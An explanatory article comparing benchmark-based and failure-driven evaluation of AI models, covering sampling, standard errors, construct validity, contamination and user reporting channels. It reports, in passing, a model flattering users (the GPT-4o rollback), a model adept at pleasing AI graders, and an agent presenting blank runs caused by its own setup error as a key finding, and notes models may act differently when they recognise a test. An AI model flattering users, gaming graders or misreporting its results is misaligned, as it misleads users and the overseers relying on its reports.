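# Problem-based and benchmark-based evaluation of AI models

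## What the two approaches test and what each assumes

Evaluating an AI model means giving it tasks and judging the results. Developers do this before they release a model, companies before they buy one, and government institutes to learn what a new model makes possible. Benchmark-based evaluation takes its tasks from standard test sets, so every model gets the same prepared questions. Problem-based evaluation builds its tasks from failures that occurred in real use, especially those that users reported.

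In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, after its test results had generally looked good. Four days after the rollout began, the company started to withdraw the update because the model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that no test in its release process tracked that behaviour.

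### Terms

Most of the examples here use an agent (an AI model that acts through software tools) that cancels customers' orders. This product is an illustration from *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar's guide for engineers.

- A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which many models take so that people can compare their scores. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, is one.
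- A benchmark suite is a collection of benchmarks that an evaluator runs together to describe a model: GPQA Diamond, say, plus Terminal-Bench for work at a computer's command line and MMLU for general knowledge.
- A score is the number that comes out, usually the share of tasks that the model passed. A model that gets 150 of 200 questions right scores 75%.
- A grader is the person, program or AI model that decides whether an output passes. For the cancellation agent, a short program can look in the order database and check that the right order is gone.
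- A transcript is the full record of an interaction, including any tools the model used. It shows whether the agent waited for the cancellation to go through before telling the customer that it had. (Engineers also say "trace".)
- A failure is an output or action that did not serve the user's purpose, broke the developer's stated rules or caused harm. The agent cancels the wrong order.
- A report is a user's or researcher's account of a failure, from a thumbs-down to a structured form. The customer writes in to complain.
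- A regression test checks whether something that once worked, or that somebody once fixed, still works. Having fixed the wrong-order bug, the developers rerun that customer's request before every later release.

"Problem-based evaluation" is a convenient label for what practitioners mostly call error analysis, or "evals" built from real failures. Husain and Shankar divide the field into "model benchmarks", which compare general-purpose models on shared tasks, and "product evals", which check whether a particular product does what its makers want. They call error analysis the most important activity in evals. People read transcripts, write down what went wrong, sort the notes into kinds of failure and count each kind. This is somewhat wider than working from complaints, because reading a random batch of transcripts also uncovers failures that nobody complained about.

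The distinction between problem-based and benchmark-based evaluation is also not sharp. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, takes its tasks from issues that people had filed against popular Python projects. These issues report real problems with the projects, not with the models being tested.

### Three different samples

A test can cover only a tiny part of what people will ask of a model, so the main thing to find out about any test is how its cases were chosen.

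A benchmark tests a model on a sample of tasks that its creators chose in advance. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes two things a single score can mean. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is performance on the larger universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has wider margins of error, so two models can differ clearly on the benchmark's questions but not on the larger universe. Even generalized accuracy covers only questions like those in the benchmark, and statistics can't establish whether a customer's questions are like them.

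Benchmark tasks are often unrepresentative of real-world work. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, matched tasks from 43 benchmarks for AI agents to US occupations. Computing and mathematics dominate the benchmarks but account for only 7.6% of American employment. They estimate that 88% of management work is digital, so agents could attempt much of it, yet it supplies only 1.4% of the benchmark examples. Legal work is 70% digital and supplies 0.3%. A language model did the matching, and human checkers agreed with it about 90% of the time, so the percentages are approximate, but mislabelling is unlikely to explain gaps this wide.

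Wang and colleagues blame "methodological convenience", meaning that benchmark authors favour tasks that are easy to state and whose results are easy to verify. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, gives a similar warning in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It says that when evaluators decide to automate grading, they are drawn towards whatever a machine can score.

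The mismatch also appears within single subjects. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) compares climate benchmarks with real conversations and finds that the benchmarks emphasize science and fact lookup, while users want applied knowledge and structured explanations. In safety testing, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares 9,089 real user queries with the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, two public collections of harmful requests. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. A difference is expected, because attacks should look unlike ordinary queries. The benchmark prompts may still closely resemble real attacks, but nobody has a large public record of real attacks to check them against.

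A problem-based test samples only failures that somebody encountered, noticed and reported. Users encounter only the failures of their current model on the tasks they already use it for. Noticing a failure is also harder than it seems. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) collected 194 ChatGPT conversations from 25 students, along with each student's account of how the conversation had gone. By those accounts, 45 conversations failed, but only seven of these were factual failures. The researchers treat seven as a lower bound because students can't report false statements they don't spot.

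Even users who notice a failure may not report it where the developer will see it. The same students rated their conversations 4.19 out of 5 on average, although 23.1% of the conversations had failed. (The students chose which conversations to submit, so the 23.1% doesn't estimate how often ChatGPT fails students in general.) One student who needed 16 follow-up exchanges and found about a tenth of the content inaccurate still gave a 4. Most users never give a rating at all. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of a chat assistant for software developers, users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 0.6% of some 36,000 turns, and complaints can only have been part of that.

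The method is attractive because the problems that get through these filters actually happened to someone who cared enough to mention them, and they may be ones that no benchmark author would have thought to test. However, they are a very unrepresentative sample of the model's usual behavior.

Neither approach samples evenly from all real use. The best evidence that this matters comes from OpenAI, where Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested two ways to forecast whether particular kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common with a new model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares forecasts based on prompts that had made earlier models misbehave with forecasts from deployment simulation, in which the new model answers a uniform sample of past conversations. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, forecasts from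 the old failures had the right direction 7 times, which is about chance, and forecasts from the uniform sample had it 12 times. Thirteen cases is a small number and OpenAI was testing its own method, but the result makes sense, because a set of past failures contains none of the conversations that used to go well and so can't show where a new model will start to go wrong.

Each kind of sample therefore suits a different question and rests on different assumptions.

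| Question | Best source of cases | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| How do these models compare? | A benchmark: tasks that its authors chose in advance | The tasks resemble the work in view; the score is evidence about the ability it claims to measure (construct validity); the models did not meet the answers in training |
| What is broken for our users? | Problem-based evaluation: failures that somebody met, noticed and passed on | Users notice what matters and speak up; the next failures resemble the last ones |
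| How often will this model fail? | An even sample of real conversations | Next month's conversations resemble last month's; the grader can tell a failure from a success |

### The case for each

Jason Wei, who had built two popular benchmarks, argues for their value in *Successful language model evals*, an essay from the GPT-4 era. Wei holds that researchers aim at benchmarks and that breakthroughs tend to appear as a sharp improvement on one of them. For example, chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out its reasoning before it answers, became known through its results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. To succeed, in Wei's account, a benchmark needs at least 1,000 examples, few mistakes, one headline number and grading that people trust. It should also be easy to run, test something researchers find meaningful, and be hard enough that models don't reach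 top scores immediately. Wei doesn't list resemblance to everyday use as a condition, and openly cares more about measuring intelligence than about measuring how well a product pleases its users.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, far fewer than the figure of 1,000. The two numbers suit different purposes. If a model passes about half its tasks, the standard error of its score (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about 9 percentage points with 30 tasks and 1.6 with 1,000. Thirty tasks are therefore enough for a team to notice that its last change broke a third of its cases, but too few to reliably rank two strong models whose scores differ by 3 points.

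In *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, Chowdhury and Kumar start from products that disappointed people. OpenAI's GPT-5 arrived with state-of-the-art scores but could not draw an accurate map of the United States. Devin, a coding agent, had impressive results on SWE-bench but got stuck in error-prone loops when people tried it on complicated problems. Chowdhury and Kumar blame leaderboards for this gap between high scores and unreliable performance, because once a score becomes a target, developers train to the test and the score stops measuring what mattered. They want evaluation to be "a product testing mechanism", in which teams test individual workflows before release and in production, using data from real users, to find out which failures occur and how they come about.

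Both anecdotes are old by now, and both writers work for organisations that carry out this kind of evaluation, but the argument doesn't depend on either point. A better model can still be unreliable at some job that no benchmark contains, and the people doing that job will be the first to know. The argument leaves open how a company should choose between six models next week when it has no reports of users' failures with any of them. Benchmarks exist for that situation, and they offer the scale and consistency that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science counts as their main strengths. Relying on reports also means that somebody has to run into a problem before anybody can write a test for it.

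Few people argue for either approach alone. Wei grants that no single benchmark evaluates language models adequately. Chowdhury and Kumar see a use for benchmarks later in a product's life, once its makers know what to measure. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance on running benchmarks, acknowledges that they "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". The disagreement is over what should guide the work. Wei thinks a key job of a research team's leader is to dictate which benchmark to optimise, while Chowdhury and Kumar would have the team begin by finding out where the product fails.

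### An invented assistant

Suppose a general-purpose assistant has 1,000,000 conversations a month and fails in four ways. All the numbers are invented. Prevalence is the share of conversations in which a failure occurs.

| Failure | Conversations per month | Prevalence | Expected in 1,000 random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatters a user about a bad plan | 40,000 | 4% | 40 |
| Ignores a format the user asked for | 30,000 | 3% | 30 |
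| Invents a source | 20,000 | 2% | 20 |
| Gives a wrong drug dose | 500 | 0.05% | 0.5 |

A suite of mathematics, science and coding benchmarks could miss all four failures. If it included a test of following instructions, the format failure would probably lower the score a little, but the suite could still miss the other three.

User reports would give yet another picture. A user who asked for a table and got five paragraphs sees the failure at once and may well report it. An invented source is discovered only when somebody tries to look it up. A user who is told that a bad plan is good leaves pleased and may even give the response a thumbs-up. Format failures could therefore easily top the list of complaints, although flattery is more common.

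The wrong doses are the hardest to find. They are the rarest of the four failures and by far the most severe, meaning that a single occurrence is the most harmful. Few users know enough to catch one, and reading transcripts at random doesn't help much either. In a month when the assistant gives out 500 wrong doses, one in every 2,000 conversations, a random sample of 1,000 conversations has about a 61% chance (0.9995^1,000) of containing none.

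## Running a standard benchmark suite and reading its scores

A benchmark can test directly for those wrong doses, which users and random samples would both mostly miss. An evaluator writes 500 dosing questions, has a pharmacist write the answer key, and puts the questions to the model before release. The evaluator can also give a rival model the same questions and compare the two scores. Complaint counts aren't comparable in this way, because a company with twice as many complaints may just have twice as many users, or users with harder problems.

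Benchmarks can also test abilities that no user has tried yet. Developers can't learn from complaints about the current model whether the next one can write a working attack on a web browser, so they test for dangerous capabilities with prepared tasks.

### From a claim to a score

An evaluation should start from the claim the score has to support, because that claim determines which benchmarks are relevant. Suppose the makers of the order-cancellation agent are considering a cheaper model. A benchmark could support or refute the claim that the cheaper model completes multi-step requests with software tools about as often as the current one, whereas "nearly as intelligent" is too vague to test. The more specific claim also rules out many famous benchmarks, such as those that ask graduate-level science questions, because they have little to do with cancelling orders.

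Averages over many benchmarks can mislead a buyer. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines benchmark scores into a single number. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the index, but trails it by 164 to 167 on the software engineering benchmarks alone. A company that chose a coding model only by the overall index would have picked the one that did worse at coding.

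Next, the evaluators set everything else that could change the score, such as the prompts, the tools, how much reasoning the model may do and how many attempts it gets. They should do this before they see any results, or they may keep adjusting the setup until the model they favour wins.

The reasoning setting alone can decide which model leads. Zvi notes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Claude Fable 5.2 leads the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis at maximum effort, but ties with its rivals one setting lower. Launch announcements don't always compare models under the same conditions. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it reported a lead of 5.5 percentage points over Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026),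 the two models ran at different effort settings, and Astra's score covered all 122 tasks while Fable's covered 113. The leaderboard had excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model replaced Fable. Those nine tasks are 7% of the test, enough to move Fable's average by a few points.

Evaluators had already met the fallback problem with an earlier version, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's safety filters kept some prompts from reaching the model. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered those prompts instead. Evaluators who used the API got a refusal unless they switched the fallback on. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that they could count each blocked prompt as a failure or let Opus 4.8 answer it. The right choice depends on what they want to claim. A score that includes Opus's answers describes the product, because people who use the app get those answers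 too, but it doesn't measure what Fable 5 can do.

The number of attempts can matter even more. If a model solves a task 80% of the time and its tries are independent, it succeeds at least once in five tries 99.97% of the time (1 − 0.2^5), but on all five only 33% of the time (0.8^5). One success is enough for a mathematician who can check each answer and keep a good one, but the cancellation agent has to get the order right for every customer. OpenAI required success on all five attempts when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra on financial spreadsheets and reports, and the model got 62.5% of the questions right by that standard.

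Evaluators then run the suite, keep the transcripts and grade the answers. A program that looks for an exact match is cheap to run and consistent, but it can reject correct answers that are written differently. Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025), a news article about research on faulty questions, describes a benchmark where the right answer was "$5" and the grader rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00". AI graders are more flexible, but they may give high scores to answers that aren't what the user wanted. Zvi finds GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly.

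Somebody should read a sample of the failed transcripts before trusting the total score. For *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to run a small experiment on other AI models. Astra set the limit on output length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these blanks as a key finding about what the models could do. Reading a few of the transcripts would have shown that the setup was at fault.

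### Two points on 500 questions

Suppose model A gets 400 of 500 questions right (80%) and model B gets 410 (82%). The standard error of a score is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions. For A that is √(0.80 × 0.20/500) = 0.0179, or about 1.8 percentage points. For B it is about 1.7. If the two models had taken separate tests of 500 questions each, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.79² + 1.72²), or about 2.5 points, which is larger than B's lead.

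But both models took the same test, and the evaluator can use that. When a test happens to contain many hard questions it pulls both scores down, so much of this uncertainty cancels out. To see how much, the evaluator lines up the results question by question:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 380 | 20 |
| A wrong | 30 | 70 |

Only the 50 questions on which the models disagree carry any information about which is better. B won 30 of them and A won 20. If b and c are those two counts, the standard error of the difference is

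√(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n = √(50 − 100/500)/500 = 0.0141

or about 1.4 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, so it runs from −0.8 to +4.8 points, and the data are still compatible with A being slightly better. Coin tosses give the same answer. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be a toss, and 50 tosses come out at least as uneven as 30 to 20 about one time in five.

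If the models kept disagreeing on a tenth of the questions, a 2-point lead would reach two standard errors on a test of about 1,000 questions with pairing, or about 3,100 without it. Pairing requires question-by-question results, which an evaluator who ran both models already has. Someone who has only the totals from two launch announcements can't do it.

Running many benchmarks also makes it more likely that some differences in scores are due to chance. If two equally good models are compared on 20 unrelated benchmarks, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) that at least one will show a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level. Evaluators avoid this problem if they choose a single benchmark in advance to test a specific claim.

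These formulas treat the questions as independent draws from a larger pool of similar ones, so they apply to what NIST calls generalized accuracy. Five questions about the same passage give an evaluator less information than five unrelated questions would, so the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. More importantly, a standard error accounts only for chance variation, so a benchmark with 100,000 questions would have a tiny standard error but could still test the wrong thing.

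### Construct validity

A model could answer 98% of the dosing questions correctly and still give dangerous advice, because real users forget to mention their kidney disease and the model doesn't ask. The score would be good evidence that the model knows the standard doses and poor evidence that it advises people safely. In other words, its construct validity is high for the narrow claim and low for the broad one. (Behaviour can differ too, if the model recognises that it is taking a test.)

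Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well benchmark authors deal with this. They break a benchmark down into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is solving grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key. Anyone who reads a GSM8K score as a measure of mathematical reasoning assumes that the task represents the phenomenon and that the metric correctly identifies right answers.

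The researchers began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences. A keyword search and an AI screen narrowed these to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers checked those by hand and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed language-model benchmark. The reviewers answered a fixed set of questions about each one.

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Convenience sampling, which means taking tasks from whatever data is easy to get, supplied all the tasks in 12.3% of the benchmarks and some of them in another 27.0%. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score doesn't predict how well a model will calculate with awkward ones. Most of the benchmarks (78.2%) came with a definition of what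 they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, such as the calculation above, to compare results.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because agreement between two reviewers coding the same paper was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The papers also run only through 2024, and some newer benchmarks are far more realistic. The Remote Labor Index consists of complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video, and people judge whether each result is at least as good as a paid professional's. In Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 reaches that standard on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark came out. The drawback is that a person has to inspect every piece of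 work.

Bean and colleagues judged validity by reading papers. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford thesis that went online in February 2026, Kearns (2025) tries to estimate it from benchmark scores. If several benchmarks all test reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the others, and this pattern should be distinct from the one across benchmarks that test, say, factual knowledge. Psychologists use such correlations to identify human abilities. With language models, however, larger models do better at almost everything, so the method finds one dominant "ability" that mostly reflects size. Computer scientists have a separate method that predicts performance from scale, but it doesn't account for measurement error in the scores.

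Kearns combines the two in a "structured capabilities model", in which an AI model's size influences its abilities and those abilities influence its scores, with an allowance for error. Kearns fitted it to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of scores. The dominant size factor disappeared, and the remaining abilities predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting better than the scale-based method did.

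This is useful progress, but it requires knowing each model's size, which the leading companies usually keep secret. Correlations between benchmarks are also limited as evidence, because the benchmarks can share errors. Kearns argues that, by the law of large numbers, many imperfect benchmarks together should give a better estimate than any one of them, but this depends on their errors being unrelated. If the answers to three mathematics benchmarks had all leaked into the training data, the scores would agree and all be too high.

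### Contamination, saturation and faulty questions

Contamination occurs when a benchmark's answers leak into a model's training data. The usual sign is that the model does well on published questions but noticeably worse on new ones of the same kind. Developers can search their training data for the benchmark's text, though a simple search misses paraphrases and translations. Outsiders normally can't see the data, so they write new questions, keep some questions private, or change the names and numbers in old ones. Kearns cites several studies in which such seemingly meaningless changes shifted scores drastically. Contamination is especially likely when benchmark authors reuse material, and 38.2% of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed took data from earlier benchmarks or human exams.

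It is hard to make fresh questions exactly as difficult as the old ones. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an example. Epoch AI has models play Slay the Spire, a strategy video game that came out nearly a decade ago, so the models have read a great deal about it. To see how much this helps them, the researchers also tried the sequel, released in 2026. At the hardest difficulty, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs in the original and 35% in the sequel. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, and top human players also do better there (about 95%, against 85% in the original), so the models' higher score doesn't show that background knowledge is irrelevant. Epoch concluded only that the models' success didn't come solely from what they had read, and the comparison supports this.

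The same game illustrates saturation, which occurs when a test is too easy to distinguish between models. At the basic difficulty, the best models win over 90% of their runs, and GPT-6 Astra wins 98%. At the hardest difficulty, Astra wins 17%, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol wins 20%, and the other models almost never win. An evaluator who ran only the basic difficulty would have missed the gap between these two models and the rest.

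Models now saturate benchmarks quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the hacking test ExploitBench. When a score is perfect, the formula for the standard error gives zero, even though the true failure rate is still uncertain. A model that fails 3% of the time would still pass 100 tasks in a row about one time in twenty.

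When models saturate a test, evaluators can replace it with a harder one or stop using it to measure progress. In its October 2026 evaluation, Epoch AI dropped a task that asked for a basic chart because Claude Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable one on the first try most of the time. Hong and colleagues add that Epoch now partly automates making such charts in its own work. Dropping easy tasks lowers the average score, so scores from before and after the change aren't comparable.

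When most models answer nearly every question in a benchmark correctly, faulty questions can change their ranking substantially, because many of the remaining "mistakes" are errors in the benchmark. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier audit that found about 5% of the questions in GSM8K invalid. The causes include ambiguous wording, wrong answer keys and graders that reject correct answers. After a revision removed such errors, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place.

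The 5% has since taken on a life of its own. Stanford HAI reported that the team had examined thousands of benchmarks and found as many as one in twenty to be invalid. The paper studied nine benchmarks, and its 5% counts questions within one of them. (The labels that the researchers used for their own GSM8K test put the share higher, at 88 questions out of 997.)

Their method for finding bad questions needs only a table of which models got which questions right. They assume that a model's total score contains all the information its answers give about its ability. It follows mathematically that the chance of a right answer must be σ(θ − z), where θ is the model's ability, z is the question's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. This is the Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. It implies that a more able model is more likely to answer any given question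 correctly. If models with high totals tend to get a question wrong and models with low totals tend to get it right, the question is probably flawed. For instance, the answer key may be incorrect, so that the strongest models lose the point for giving the true answer.

The calculation takes about a minute for 1,000 questions. Experts then checked the flagged questions, and on the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of them were flawed. The method still misses some flawed questions, such as those with an error that affects strong and weak models alike. It can also flag a good question that needs a different skill from the rest, because it assumes the whole benchmark measures one ability. A person therefore still has to review the flagged questions, although Truong and colleagues found that a language model can do a first review and leave the expert to check its reasoning.

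Outside audits of benchmarks are also starting. Epoch AI launched its Benchmark Reviews programme in autumn 2026 (Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). In the eight reviews that Mantell and Stewart listed later in October, one benchmark passed, three were flawed and four had too little published information for a verdict.

### Benchmark scores and Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI also tested whether its index predicts how useful models are for its own employees' work. In the October round, it gave six models 11 tasks from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of experiments. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. The score was the share of Epoch's quality requirements that the work met, and 100% meant Epoch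 could safely hand the task over to the model.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 65%, and their index scores were also close, at 169 and 166. Hong and colleagues warn against reading 65% as two-thirds of the way to automation. The models may have met the easier requirements, and all of that work would have been sent back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

In November Epoch tested newer models on its own work. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had by then set a record of 174 on the index, and *AI #195* (Zvi) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched it. On Epoch's work, however, Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the six models met the standard for employees.

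A gap of 17 points is large, but it comes from only about a dozen tasks. If the gap between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, its average over 11 tasks has a standard error of 6 points, so a 17-point gap is very unlikely to be luck. If the standard deviation is 30 points, the standard error is 9 and the result is much less certain. Making only one attempt per task, as in the October round, adds more noise. The graders also applied one organisation's standards, including its chart preferences, to the kind of work a research institute does.

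Other tests of professional work put the two models in the opposite order. Astra led on Agents' Last Exam, under the unequal conditions described earlier. It also came first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from 11 fields, although Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call Astra bad at software engineering. They chose fields where they expect the best models to matter most, including chip design and quantitative trading, and deliberately left out government and real estate, so another model might have won with different fields.

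Epoch's result is evidence that two models with the same index score can differ a lot on one organisation's work, so the organisation can't use the index to choose between them. It doesn't show that Fable is the better model for everyone. The index does seem to be a fair guide to bigger differences. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, generally trail on benchmarks, and in October they struggled even with Epoch's well-defined tasks.

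The October round also suggests where high benchmark scores may not carry over to useful work. The leading models did best on clearly specified jobs such as coding and data analysis, which are also the easiest to turn into benchmark questions. They did worse when they had to judge what was wanted. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, with plenty of examples to follow, Fable 5.1 included so much information that the result was hard to read, while Epoch's designer made a simple chart. Zvi collected users' reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra and found a similar complaint. Most of the feedback was negative despite the model's high scores, and Zvi concluded that it solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wants.

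## Finding failures in real use

Zvi could collect complaints about GPT-6.2 Astra because people had posted them publicly. Most failures leave less evidence. Developers hear about them through several channels, each of which captures only part of what happened.

### From the thumbs-down to the public complaint

The thumbs-down button is the easiest way for a user to report a bad answer. It records that somebody disliked a particular answer. Anthropic also stores the whole conversation for up to five years when a user rates one of Claude's answers, according to its page *Is my data used for model training?* But the button doesn't record what the user was trying to do. A student who gives an essay outline a thumbs-down might have wanted a shorter outline, a different argument or a finished essay, and the transcript may not show which. *Feedback by Design* (2026), which investigates why people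 give chat assistants so little detailed feedback, cites research that found thumbs ratings and short comments to be noisy, sparse and mostly limited to accepting or rejecting an answer.

Some products have a command for reporting bugs, which captures far more than a rating. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the /feedback command sends the company the full conversation history, including code. Claude Code also sometimes asks users how the session is going, but according to Anthropic's *Data usage*, it records only their rating. Engineers can plot the ratings and notice a bad week, but they need transcripts to find out what went wrong. However, only people who know about the command and don't mind sharing their code will use it.

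A support ticket describes what the user was trying to do but gives few technical details. A customer of the order-cancellation agent will explain which order they wanted to cancel and how the mistake affected them, but they won't know which model the agent runs on. The support staff may also refund the money and close the ticket without telling the engineers.

People can complain publicly without filling out a form, and a burst of complaints can alert a developer to a problem that nobody had thought to measure. But people tend to post a screenshot of the worst moment without the messages that led up to it. The number of posts is also a poor guide to how common a failure is, since thousands of people may share one funny example.

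### What a usable report contains

Before engineers can fix a failure they usually have to reproduce it. Suppose a customer asked the agent to cancel a jacket and it cancelled a pair of shoes instead. A usable report would contain:

- The model. The shop may use a cheaper one for simple requests.
- The version. Developers update models without renaming the product, so this week's agent may not make last week's mistake.
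- The access route, in this case the chat window on the shop's website. The same model may have different instructions and tools in the phone app.
- The transcript, including the agent's calls to the order database.
- What the customer wanted: to cancel the jacket and keep the shoes.
- What went wrong: the agent cancelled the shoes and told the customer that the jacket was gone.

The shop's software can attach the model, version, route and transcript automatically, but only the customer can explain what they wanted.

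Existing reporting forms often miss technical details. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers want to know the model, the version, the access route and the user's location, which matters because local laws differ. Claude, for example, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people reach it through Anthropic's website, the API or other companies' products. Most of the forms examined in the paper had a field for the model's name but either left out the other details or relied on free text for them.

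### Asking users how it went

Ojewale and colleagues tried to collect the transcript, the purpose and the outcome together. For their MonitrLLM pilot, published in August 2026, they gave 26 students at one American university a browser extension with a five-field form. The students described each ChatGPT conversation, stated its purpose, explained how it had gone, rated it and pasted a link to the transcript. In two weeks they sent in 206 reports, 194 of which, from 25 students, had a transcript the researchers could analyse.

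Nearly a quarter of these conversations failed, although the students gave them high ratings on average. The researchers counted a failure only when the student's note or rating indicated that the conversation hadn't achieved its goal. In 15 of the 45 failures, the most common kind, ChatGPT answered a different question from the one the student meant. In another 10, repeated attempts never produced anything usable. In 11, the student was dissatisfied but the researchers couldn't work out why, even with the notes.

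Conversations with at least one follow-up message failed 30.0% of the time, compared with 12.0% for single exchanges. A developer who treats long conversations as a sign of engagement would count many failures as successes. Long conversations don't necessarily cause failures, since a student who gets a good answer straight away has little reason to continue, and coding tasks had both many follow-ups and a high failure rate.

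The pilot was small and self-selected. The two percentages are about 36 failures in 119 conversations and 9 in 75. The gap is probably real among the conversations the 25 students submitted, but it could be much smaller or larger than 2.5 times. Other users may also behave differently from these students, who knew researchers would read their notes.

### Short forms and long forms

Outside researchers can often describe a flaw much better than ordinary users, but they have trouble getting their reports to the right people. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and public databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Only 3 of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. Anyone who found a flaw affecting several companies'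 models had to fill in a different form for each one, and there was little sign that developers share reports with their competitors.

The forms ranged from 7 fields, for OpenAI's programme on the bounty platform Bugcrowd, to 53 for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Researchers wanted short forms and the people who receive reports wanted long ones. Both preferences are reasonable, because extra fields discourage some people from finishing a report, but an engineer may spend an afternoon working out a missing detail. Suppose a short form brings in 100 reports, of which engineers can reproduce 20, and a long form brings in 15, of which they can reproduce 12. The short form leads to more reproducible failures, but also to 80 reports that engineers can't reproduce, compared with 3 for the long form. A company with one person reading reports might reasonably choose the long one.

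FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built, tries to avoid this problem by asking different people different questions. Its form has 6 required fields and up to 30 in all. It opens with three yes-or-no questions, and the answers determine which other fields appear: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Because possessing or sending evidence of such material can be a crime, the system directs people to the proper authorities instead. FLARE-AI produces one machine-readable report that the researcher can send to several companies and databases at once.

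This design seems sensible, and security researchers tested prototypes by reporting real flaws they had found. Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether the design leads to more reports or faster fixes.

### One bad output or a systematic flaw

Bug bounties pay outsiders for the flaws they find. The security industry developed them for ordinary software, where one working attack proves that a vulnerability exists. An exercise at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024 showed why language models need a different standard. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 participants tried to find flaws in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They submitted 200 reports, and the organisers paid out $7,400.

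To win, a report had to show that the model violated its published documentation. Many participants submitted a single prompt that had produced a harmful answer. The judges most often rejected reports for demonstrating a known kind of failure only once. A language model gives a bad answer some of the time, so its developer may learn nothing new from one bad answer. The judges wanted evidence of a systematic flaw, one that recurs across a class of requests.

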